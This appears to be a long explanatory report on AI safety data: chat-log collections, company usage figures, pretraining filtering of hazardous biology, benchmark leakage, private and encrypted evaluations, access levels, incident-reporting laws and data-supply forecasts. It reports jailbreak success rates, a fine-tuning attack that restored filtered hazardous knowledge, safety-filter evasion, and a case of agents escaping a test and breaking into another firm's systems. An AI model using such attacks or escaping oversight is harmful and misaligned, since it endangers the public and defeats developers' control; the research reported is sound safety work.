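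Both teams tried to remove personal details but deliberately kept unsafe conversations, which makes the collections useful for safety work. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. They also tracked jailbreaks that users had copied from social media. The best known, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times and drew a toxic reply in 16% of cases, while a much rarer one did so in 71%. Zheng and colleagues used flagged messages to train a small moderation model that came close to GPT-4 on 110 difficult cases. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew on 100,000 ordinary English conversations from WildChat.

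The people in these collections are unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their visitors as hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that such sessions tend to open with hostile or explicit prompts. WildChat's users had to find a page on a site for programmers, often through links on Reddit. They didn't need an account, which probably attracted people with something to hide. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, although WildChat is probably still the best public dataset of its kind.

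A collection of a million conversations can also contain too few about a rare subject. In WildChat, which is about that size, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only about 1,300 user messages for self-harm. Researchers could learn a good deal by reading them all, but WildChat does not record users' ages, so they could not tell whether teenagers get worse answers than adults.

The data is also becoming outdated. An expanded WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later traffic that did not look like conversation, and used only the part before September 2024. That part is more than two years old and is of little use for studying agents that work for hours with tools. The same study used Bing Copilot logs, which its researchers could not release.

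Other teams ask users directly for their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested theirs from OpenAI under EU data protection law and passed them on. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real life. Donors choose what to share, and they may well withhold conversations that were frightening or humiliating. Their privacy also limits what researchers can pass on, so the next team usually has to collect its own data. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, collected histories from four chatbots but does not share the raw text with third parties.

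Public bodies also withhold conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes with 24 example transcripts and the measurements needed to reproduce its results. A policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, forbids sharing the other transcripts, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### What companies now publish

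When Nicholas wrote in 2024, AI companies revealed almost nothing about how people used their products. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish regular figures.

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations. The measures in its January 2026 report come from Claude's answers to set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the next report used a million conversations from February. These came from both the Claude app and the service businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Strauss and colleagues had criticised Anthropic's earlier analysis for leaving those businesses out. Each of these reports covered a single week, but Anthropic's *Economic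 Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced continuous daily sampling and linked users' survey answers to their usage. Anthropic releases the figures behind its reports for other researchers to analyse.

OpenAI started a similar project, Signals, in February 2026. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes it as a set of public indicators and downloadable datasets with identifying details removed. They show, for example, how adoption varies by country and how much use is for work.

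The two sets of figures are hard to compare because Anthropic samples conversations, whereas at least some of OpenAI's series count people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, for example, reports each language's share of the adults who used ChatGPT in the previous week. A person who talks to a chatbot 50 times in a week would count once in those shares but could count up to 50 times in Anthropic's sample.

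Both projects mainly track economic change, and they do this far better than the public collections can, but they are much less useful for safety research. A table of tasks may show that many people ask Claude about medicines, but not how often it gave a dangerous dose. Researchers cannot study teenagers with series that cover only adults. Outsiders also have to trust Claude's judgement of its own success, because they cannot read the transcripts and grade them independently.

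### What a model learned from

Some safety questions concern the training text rather than the conversations. Suppose a model can explain how a certain mutation helps a virus spread. It may have learned this from a handful of papers or worked it out from general biology. Removing those papers would help only in the first case, and the most direct way to tell which case applies is to retrain the model without them.

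*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, run at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. It focuses mainly on downloadable models, which anyone can modify. Developers usually make such models safer after pretraining, and an attacker can often undo that work with a few hundred more training steps. The team tested whether a model that had never read the hazardous material would be harder to corrupt.

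Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. A two-stage filter removed documents on dangerous biology. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier could then examine the rest and keep those on harmless biology, using less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough of the listed terms to need checking, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

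To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. But a model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

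The team then simulated an attack by training the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards that the team had added to other models after pretraining.

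O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection filtering gives. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could run a longer one. They suspect that attackers would find good training text harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A simpler weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, which an agent could find by searching the web. A second safeguard fixed this, but combining further training with text in the prompt defeated every defence the team had.

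Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. In earlier experiments, models pretrained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests can arise without any particular document. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of results.

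Researchers have not settled how well filtering works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls it the safer option as long as safeguards added later remain weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker could undo its effects with relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking hazardous sentences instead of removing them, so that a model can learn what they contain and when to refuse. In its experiments, models refused more precisely when they knew more about the dangerous subject.

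O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiment without any company's data, but open data cannot show whether the results hold for the far larger models that people use. Several leading developers had said that they filtered pretraining text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Those details would be more useful to most outsiders than the text itself, because few could afford to retrain a large model. Releasing the text can also be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

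### Records of how safety researchers work

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One proposal is for these researchers to record themselves at work so that developers can train models to help them. The records would include document edit histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, meetings and occasional spoken commentary. A ten-page paper may contain the results of years of thought, but it leaves out most of the false starts. A model trained on edit histories could learn to predict a researcher's next revision, and so perhaps learn the steps that turn a rough idea into a good one.

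Alignment researchers might benefit more than other fields from AI that speeds up research if they had good records of their work and those fields did not. This matters because the same AI will also speed up the work of making models more powerful. But many people would hate to work under constant recording, and a thief could steal years of sensitive work at once. One researcher who tried narrating his work estimated that doing so made it take 10–20% longer.

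The experience of two recent graduates suggests caution about collecting data before anyone has a definite use for it. In 2022 they spent about half a summer considering a company that would supply alignment researchers with data written or labelled by skilled people. A charitable fund had listed the idea among projects it wanted to see. The pair interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom used such data, and heard that collecting it was slow and painful. Someone at OpenAI estimated that data collection took 60% of the effort on one project.

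Even so, they decided not to start the company, because no laboratory wanted an outside supplier badly enough. Most customers of an existing vendor, Surge AI, were fairly satisfied, and several laboratories were building their own teams. Much of the difficulty also came from the research itself, because researchers often change their instructions after seeing the first batch of data, and an outside company cannot easily make those decisions for them. The fund then took the idea off its list.

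The two founders also turned down a prize for making a dataset of 100 interactive stories, each about 300,000 words long, with notes on what the narrator was thinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, had offered up to $1.2 million for the stories, which it wanted for training models whose reasoning people could read. The founders doubted that enough writers would finish such long stories, and thought the plans for using them were vague. Researchers had told them that a good dataset usually starts from a clear purpose.

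That objection also applies to recording researchers' work, since the plan is to collect everything now and find the best use later. But the interviews were about hiring people to write and label examples, so they do not show that recordings would be useless. Researchers who work through AI agents now also leave a record of instructions, failed attempts and corrections without extra effort. Whoever runs the agent may keep that record, so AI companies probably already have much of what the proposal called for, at least for their own staff.

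### Safety research that companies do not publish

Companies also keep some of their finished safety research to themselves. If three of them separately discover that a training method hides bad behaviour instead of removing it, two have repeated the first one's work. A fourth that never tests for this may release a model with hidden bad behaviour.

Outsiders cannot measure how much research stays private, but there are signs that much of it does. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which had also taken on more product work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Similarly,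 Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car developers kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

Companies have reasons other than commercial secrecy for not publishing results, and secrecy may not be the main one. Writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to justify the time. Some findings would help attackers, and others would make models more powerful. Training on human ratings, for example, began as an alignment technique and helped turn language models into successful products. If another team repeats unpublished work, the effort isn't always wasted, because it can expose mistakes.

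This reply accounts for a lot of unpublished work, but its last point is weak. A repeated experiment exposes a mistake only if someone can compare the two results, and nobody can do that while both stay private. If papers take too much work to write, that is a good reason to share results, including failures, in a form that takes less. O'Brien and colleagues described one failure in two pages of their paper. Anthropic had reported some success in changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, so they tried adding false biology to their training data. It did not improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. Other laboratories with the same idea can now read about these problems before paying for the computing.

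## Ways to share safety data without spoiling tests or exposing people

Publishing safety data can do harm. Test items that appear online may end up in training data and stop working as a test, and some items would help someone make a weapon. Usage logs contain details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels. Records of how a company trains and tests its models are useful to its rivals. An arrangement that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

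### How leaked tests raise scores

Researchers can seldom measure how contamination affects a commercial model's score, because they would need a second copy of the model that had never seen the test. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made both copies of a model. Singh generated 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary code that nobody could work out from the task. Singh then split the tasks in half and trained two small add-ons for the same model, each on the answers to a different half, so that for every task one version of the model had seen the answer and the other hadn't.

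Without training on the answers, the two models in the experiment scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Training on the answers raised their scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost as large after Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after a deeper change to how the tasks were set up. A developer who searches training data only for exact copies of test questions can therefore miss text that still raises the score. But nobody can use these figures to correct scores on another benchmark, because Singh chose how strongly the add-ons influenced the model and repeated each answer many times in training.

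Training on whole tests can have a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model trained on 15,000 clean examples with one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The second averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that something similar has happened to released models. The researchers took four downloadable models that had been pretrained but not post-trained, gave each a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the test's next questions and their answers in order, and in one case copied a typo from the original. Over many such runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

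The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The detected leaks added at most 16.6 points, since the model would probably have solved some of those problems anyway. Undetected leaks could have added more, because the researchers counted only items that the model reproduced almost word for word.

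Tests for agents can leak too. Many score the agent's work with a program the agent is not supposed to see. When the same researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included rules that appeared only in the hidden scoring program on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor. A second model identified these rules, and some were guessable. For example, one task asked for harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden rules were the ranges of the four voices, which any harmony textbook gives.

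All of these experiments used tests of ability. Evidence for safety tests is scarcer and harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one safety filter correctly classified 64.8% of published prompts but only 24.1% of 145 new ones. Professional language hid the purpose of the new prompts, so the filter may have done worse because they were harder.

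Contamination could easily be mistaken for safety. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of unfamiliar harmful requests but has learned to refuse every request it saw in training. If half of a test has leaked into its training data, the model will give unsafe answers to only 5% of the test requests, even though it is no safer with requests it hasn't seen.

### Private tests and who can check them

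The simplest protection is to keep the test items private. Gray Swan does this with the benchmarks behind its Frontier Hazard Tracker and shows the public only the scores. In early December 2026 the tracker had reports on 78 model releases. In its test of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's researchers draw on attacks that members of the public devise in prize competitions, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024.

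However, outsiders cannot check whether the requests were dangerous or whether Gray Swan labelled the answers correctly. O'Brien and colleagues could discover that WMDP-Bio rewards choosing the longest answer only because its questions were public. A private test with the same flaw could keep producing misleading scores for years.

Readers have to trust whoever runs a private test. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* page advertises testing and security services to the companies that build leading models. This work gives Gray Swan expertise, but also a reason to avoid offending its customers. Its published methodology and independence policy help, but they don't let readers check the test questions for flaws.

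A tester can reduce the need for trust by publishing part of the test. *GIM* (2026) describes a benchmark with a public half and a private half. The ratings of 47 model configurations were almost identical on the two halves, with a correlation of about 0.97. Critics can inspect the public items, and a model that did much better on them than on the private ones would look suspicious. No model did, perhaps because the public items had not been online for long. The comparison only works if both halves are of the same kind and quality, which outsiders still have to take on trust.

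Private items can also leak during testing. Anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's online service sends the prompts to the developer in readable form. The developer can promise not to store them, but the tester cannot confirm this, and a prompt could reach a future training set by accident.

### A test that neither side can read

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the prompts from the developer and the model from the tester. The method uses a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The team tested a Google model, and half of its members work at Google.

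The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and a change to the software would change the fingerprint. The developer and the tester each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. If it does, the developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted prompts. The chip runs the test, releases only the agreed results, and destroys its memory keys when it shuts down.

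This works if both sides can read all the code, but a developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the tester can accept code it cannot read.

In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers to its prompts. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The pilot showed the public that the method could work with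 a company's real model, but not how safe that model was.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. MINT Research reports that rewriting all of Google's code to use approved functions was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services helped sign and verify the fingerprint. The tester therefore still relied partly on the company it was testing. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense is in legal agreements and code review. The method has not yet been extended to models too large for a single chip. The public also could not check whether the questions were good, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

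### Dangerous items and levels of access

Some safety data would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if no developer ever trained on it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that full transcripts of a company's tests might contain information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Nobody can measure how much harm a withheld document would have done, but the attack in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment restored dangerous knowledge to a model by training it on documents of this kind, which is a good reason not to post them online.

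The usual method is structured access, which lets approved people use data or a model under set conditions without receiving an unrestricted copy. The term covers very different arrangements, from a few days of querying a model to a full inspection of how it works. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can specify which they mean.

| | Access to the model | Data and records | Time |
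|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, including of versions without safety training or filters | Topics included in and excluded from training; the company's statements about its own test results; how well its filters perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see how likely it considers each next token | The same, plus detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days |
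| AL3 | Also examine and alter the model's internal workings | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and the data used for safety training | More than 20 working days |

Under AL3, evaluators would see the data used to teach a model to refuse, including the attack prompts, so AL3 carries the greatest risk if something leaks.

Evaluators have often received less than AL1. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no outside evaluator who had used full access to a closed model's internals. They relied on public information, so companies may have allowed more in private. They believe companies could offer AL2 now, because existing contracts and technical controls can handle most of the added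 risk.

The levels are designed for finding dangerous abilities in a particular model, usually before release. None of them includes usage logs, so they would be of limited use to the researchers who want that data. An evaluator with AL3 access could study every layer of a model without learning how often teenagers ask it about self-harm.

### Private lives in usage logs

Removing names from a log does not make it anonymous, because what people write can identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of user names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot are usually longer than search queries and often more intimate. A person who never gives their name may still describe their employer, a rare disease and a divorce.

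Researchers could instead read logs in a secure room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely let inspectors examine confidential documents on company premises, with screened staff, escorts and restrictions on network connections. They propose such rooms for model evaluators, but they would also suit research on logs. The transcripts would stay in the room, researchers would work on the company's machines, and only results that passed a privacy check would leave. National statistics offices already give researchers access to census and tax records on similar terms.

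The company decides who may enter a secure room, and if its own staff perform the privacy check, they will see unwelcome results before anyone else does. Other researchers cannot repeat the analysis unless the company admits them too. An independent body could choose the researchers and check what leaves the room. This would remove much of the company's influence, but the company would have to agree to it or a law would have to require it.

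Published summaries, such as Anthropic's usage reports, are cheaper and reach more people. Their main weakness for safety research is that privacy rules tend to hide rare events. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous advice about a drug dose. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten of these. If the company divided them by country and age group, most groups would contain one case or none. It would have to withhold those figures to avoid exposing individuals, whereas a researcher in a secure room could read all ten conversations.

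Companies also publish reports on misuse. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, listed eight such reports from OpenAI since February 2024. In them, OpenAI names groups that used its models for purposes such as fraud, hacking or political influence, describes their methods and identifies the accounts it closed. Anthropic and Google have published similar reports, but the institute found none covering Meta's leading models. The reports give outsiders concrete cases, which a table of usage cannot. But companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which of those cases to publish, so nobody can use the reports to estimate how common misuse is.

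### Trade secrets and exchange between companies

A full description of how a company selects its training data and teaches its models to refuse would help competitors copy its methods. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design even from limited access, such as seeing the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. People who test models for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

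*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after a project ends. It rates each risk for six kinds of access, including access to training data and to evaluation data. Google supported the report, which was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The ratings are expert judgements of risk, not measurements of how often leaks happen. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

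Companies can rely mostly on ordinary measures, such as making evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, giving them accounts that expire, showing them only what they need and recording which files they open. But a confidentiality agreement that protects a trade secret can also keep a bad test result from the public, unless it clearly separates the two.

Companies can also share safety information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to do so. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains, the agreement covers three categories:

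- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, or acting without human control.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes. For example, a company could turn a rival's list of jailbreaks into training examples that close a known gap, but could not use the list to make its product more attractive. The Forum also aims to run the exchange in compliance with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other.

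The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used their information-sharing agreement to develop test datasets of biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. It plans to share some material more widely without publishing it, because the material could be misused.

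Neither document reveals how many items members have exchanged, which companies contributed most, or what any of them fixed as a result. The Frontier Model Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but describes none. Publishing the numbers of items shared and flaws fixed would not help an attacker, so the risk of misuse does not justify withholding them.

An earlier set of promises had the same weakness. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, but the average for all 16 was only 53%. A low score could mean that a company had broken its promises or merely that it had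 not published evidence of keeping them, and nobody had set up a way to find out which.

The agreement could spare companies some of the repeated work described in the previous section. A discovery that a training method hides bad behaviour might well count as a weakness in a model, but evidence that a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. University researchers have no access to the exchange, which the Forum intends to extend to other leading AI companies first.

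### What developers must report to governments

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is ongoing, usually voluntary, and meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and getting systems running safely again. A company that files a report on time may still be bad at containing the damage, and the agency that receives the report may not have the staff to act on it.

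California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require reports of "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that both laws define the term identically. Three of the four types require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

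In California, developers have 15 days to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report to a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in immediate danger. In New York, they will have 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the definition covers even a 2026 case in which a company's agents escaped from a test and broke into another firm's systems.

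These laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. That may be enough to alert an official, who can then ask questions, but it is too little for a researcher who wants to know why a safeguard failed. The reports also leave out near misses and ordinary use. Nobody can use the number of reports to calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many people used the models and for what. The reports go to an agency rather than to researchers, and Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws limit how much officials can share of what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

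The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires much more of companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe the sequence of events, the model's role and the root cause. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. These reports could support a proper investigation, but companies send them to the authorities, and they cover only serious incidents.

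People disagree about whether to require reports of lesser events. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also fears that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Arnold and Llerena want reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and think a wide definition is reasonable when each report is short.

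The Forum's members would have to write these reports, so they have an interest in keeping the definition narrow. Its point about volume is also weak when a report is only a paragraph long and an agency can sort reports by severity. The fear of discouraging information sharing is more serious, but legislators could address it by stating that sharing through the Forum does not by itself create a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. If agencies passed these on, researchers could at least count near misses across the industry.

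## How forecasters estimate when public text runs out

AI companies want private records partly because they expect to use up the public web. The best-known forecast of when this will happen comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the supply of text with developers' demand for it. They revised the work heavily in 2024, and their new median estimate is that by 2028, if past trends continue, developers will train a single model on as much text as the usable public web can provide.

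### Counting the public web

The supply side is an estimate of the public text stock, the human-written text on the public web that developers could use for training. Villalobos and colleagues start with everything that search engines index:

stock = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^(years since 2024)

where g is the yearly growth rate. With 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, the stock in 2024 is 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens.

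The page count is the hardest number to find. The researchers used the size of Google's index as a stand-in and estimated it from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from 100 words varied widely, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. The estimate also depends on the source of the result counts, since Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used.

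Multiplying the central values gives 440 trillion tokens, but the published median is 510 trillion because the team gave each input a range and drew many random combinations. The median probably came out higher because the ranges are lopsided. A token might be as short as 2 bytes, which would double the stock, or as long as 5, which would cut it by only a fifth. The page count could be anywhere from about 40% of the central figure to almost five times that figure.

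The 95% interval for the stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, a factor of 16. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count, which alone varies by a factor of 12. Growth matters much less, because even at 10% a year the stock would increase by less than half in four years. The team assumed growth of between 0% and 10% a year, since old pages vanish as new ones appear.

### From raw text to usable text

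Much of the text on the web is too low in quality to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from mixed evidence that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. In one experiment they cite, the best results came from keeping a tenth of the original crawl, and using the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Another team removed only about 30% of the text with its filters and got better results than with hand-picked collections.

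Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens and that about 45% of its pages are in English. Keeping 10% to 40% of the English text would leave 6 to 23 trillion tokens. Ai2's pool of cleaned English web pages for Olmo 3 provides a rough check. It contained 8.14 trillion tokens, near the bottom of that range.

The second adjustment increases the stock because developers can train on the same text more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. In the forecast, repetition makes good text worth three to five times its actual size. With middle values for both adjustments, the effective stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens, of which only about 100 trillion are unique. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a web summary of the revised paper, gives a lower effective stock of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion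 to 1,000 trillion.

The same two adjustments account for most of the change in the forecast since 2022, when Epoch expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, around half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which made the estimate five times larger. Allowing for repeated training on the same text then multiplied it by another two to five. The old forecast was still circulating in April 2024, when Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford University's AI Index was warning of a shortage within months, while Epoch was already preparing a forecast with a later date.

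### How much repeated text is worth

The allowance for repetition comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on varying amounts of fresh and repeated text. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A model with 8.7 billion parameters (adjustable settings) trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

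They fitted this formula to their results:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have worked equally well. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the experiments put it at about 15. For 100 billion different tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
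|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion |
| 64 | 6,400 billion | 1,578 billion |

Training on a text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much fresh text. Going from 16 passes to 64 takes four times as much computing but increases the text's value by only half. However often a developer repeats a text, it is never worth more than fresh text 16 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues considered a multiplier for repetition as high as 15 but settled on a maximum of five, because anything near 15 would waste too much computing.

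The formula cannot represent repetition that makes a model worse, which happens when the model begins to memorise its training text at the expense of patterns that apply elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues themselves saw loss rise midway through training in models that made 44 passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared small models trained on repeated text with identical models trained on fresh text. Where they also had a model trained only once on the same text, about a quarter of the models trained on repeated text ended up worse than that model.

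Chai and Xiong define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where D is the total number of tokens processed and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss. If η is 1, repeats are as good as fresh text, and if it is 0, they are worthless. In their main experiment, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where N is the number of parameters. That is about five and a half passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten and a half at 300. The 2023 formula does not reach the same point until about 25 passes.

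These results are much less favourable to heavy repetition, but they roughly support the multiplier in the forecast. If a developer makes five and a half passes and the repeats are worth half as much as fresh text, the text is worth 1 + 4.5 × 0.5, or about 3.3 times its size. With ten and a half passes, it is worth about 5.8 times its size. But the largest model in the main experiment had only 361 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for commercial models. In separate runs with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion, so the multiplier could shrink if models keep growing while the stock of text does not.

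Better training methods could have the opposite effect. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that repetition eventually does harm and that computing is then better used to train a larger model. But they cut the penalty for repetition by about 70% with strong weight decay, which discourages large parameter values and so makes memorising harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) corrects for excessive repetition and tests whether several models trained on the same text do better together. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats text as fixed and computing as unlimited, whereas earlier studies usually assumed that fresh text was plentiful.

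### When demand would catch up

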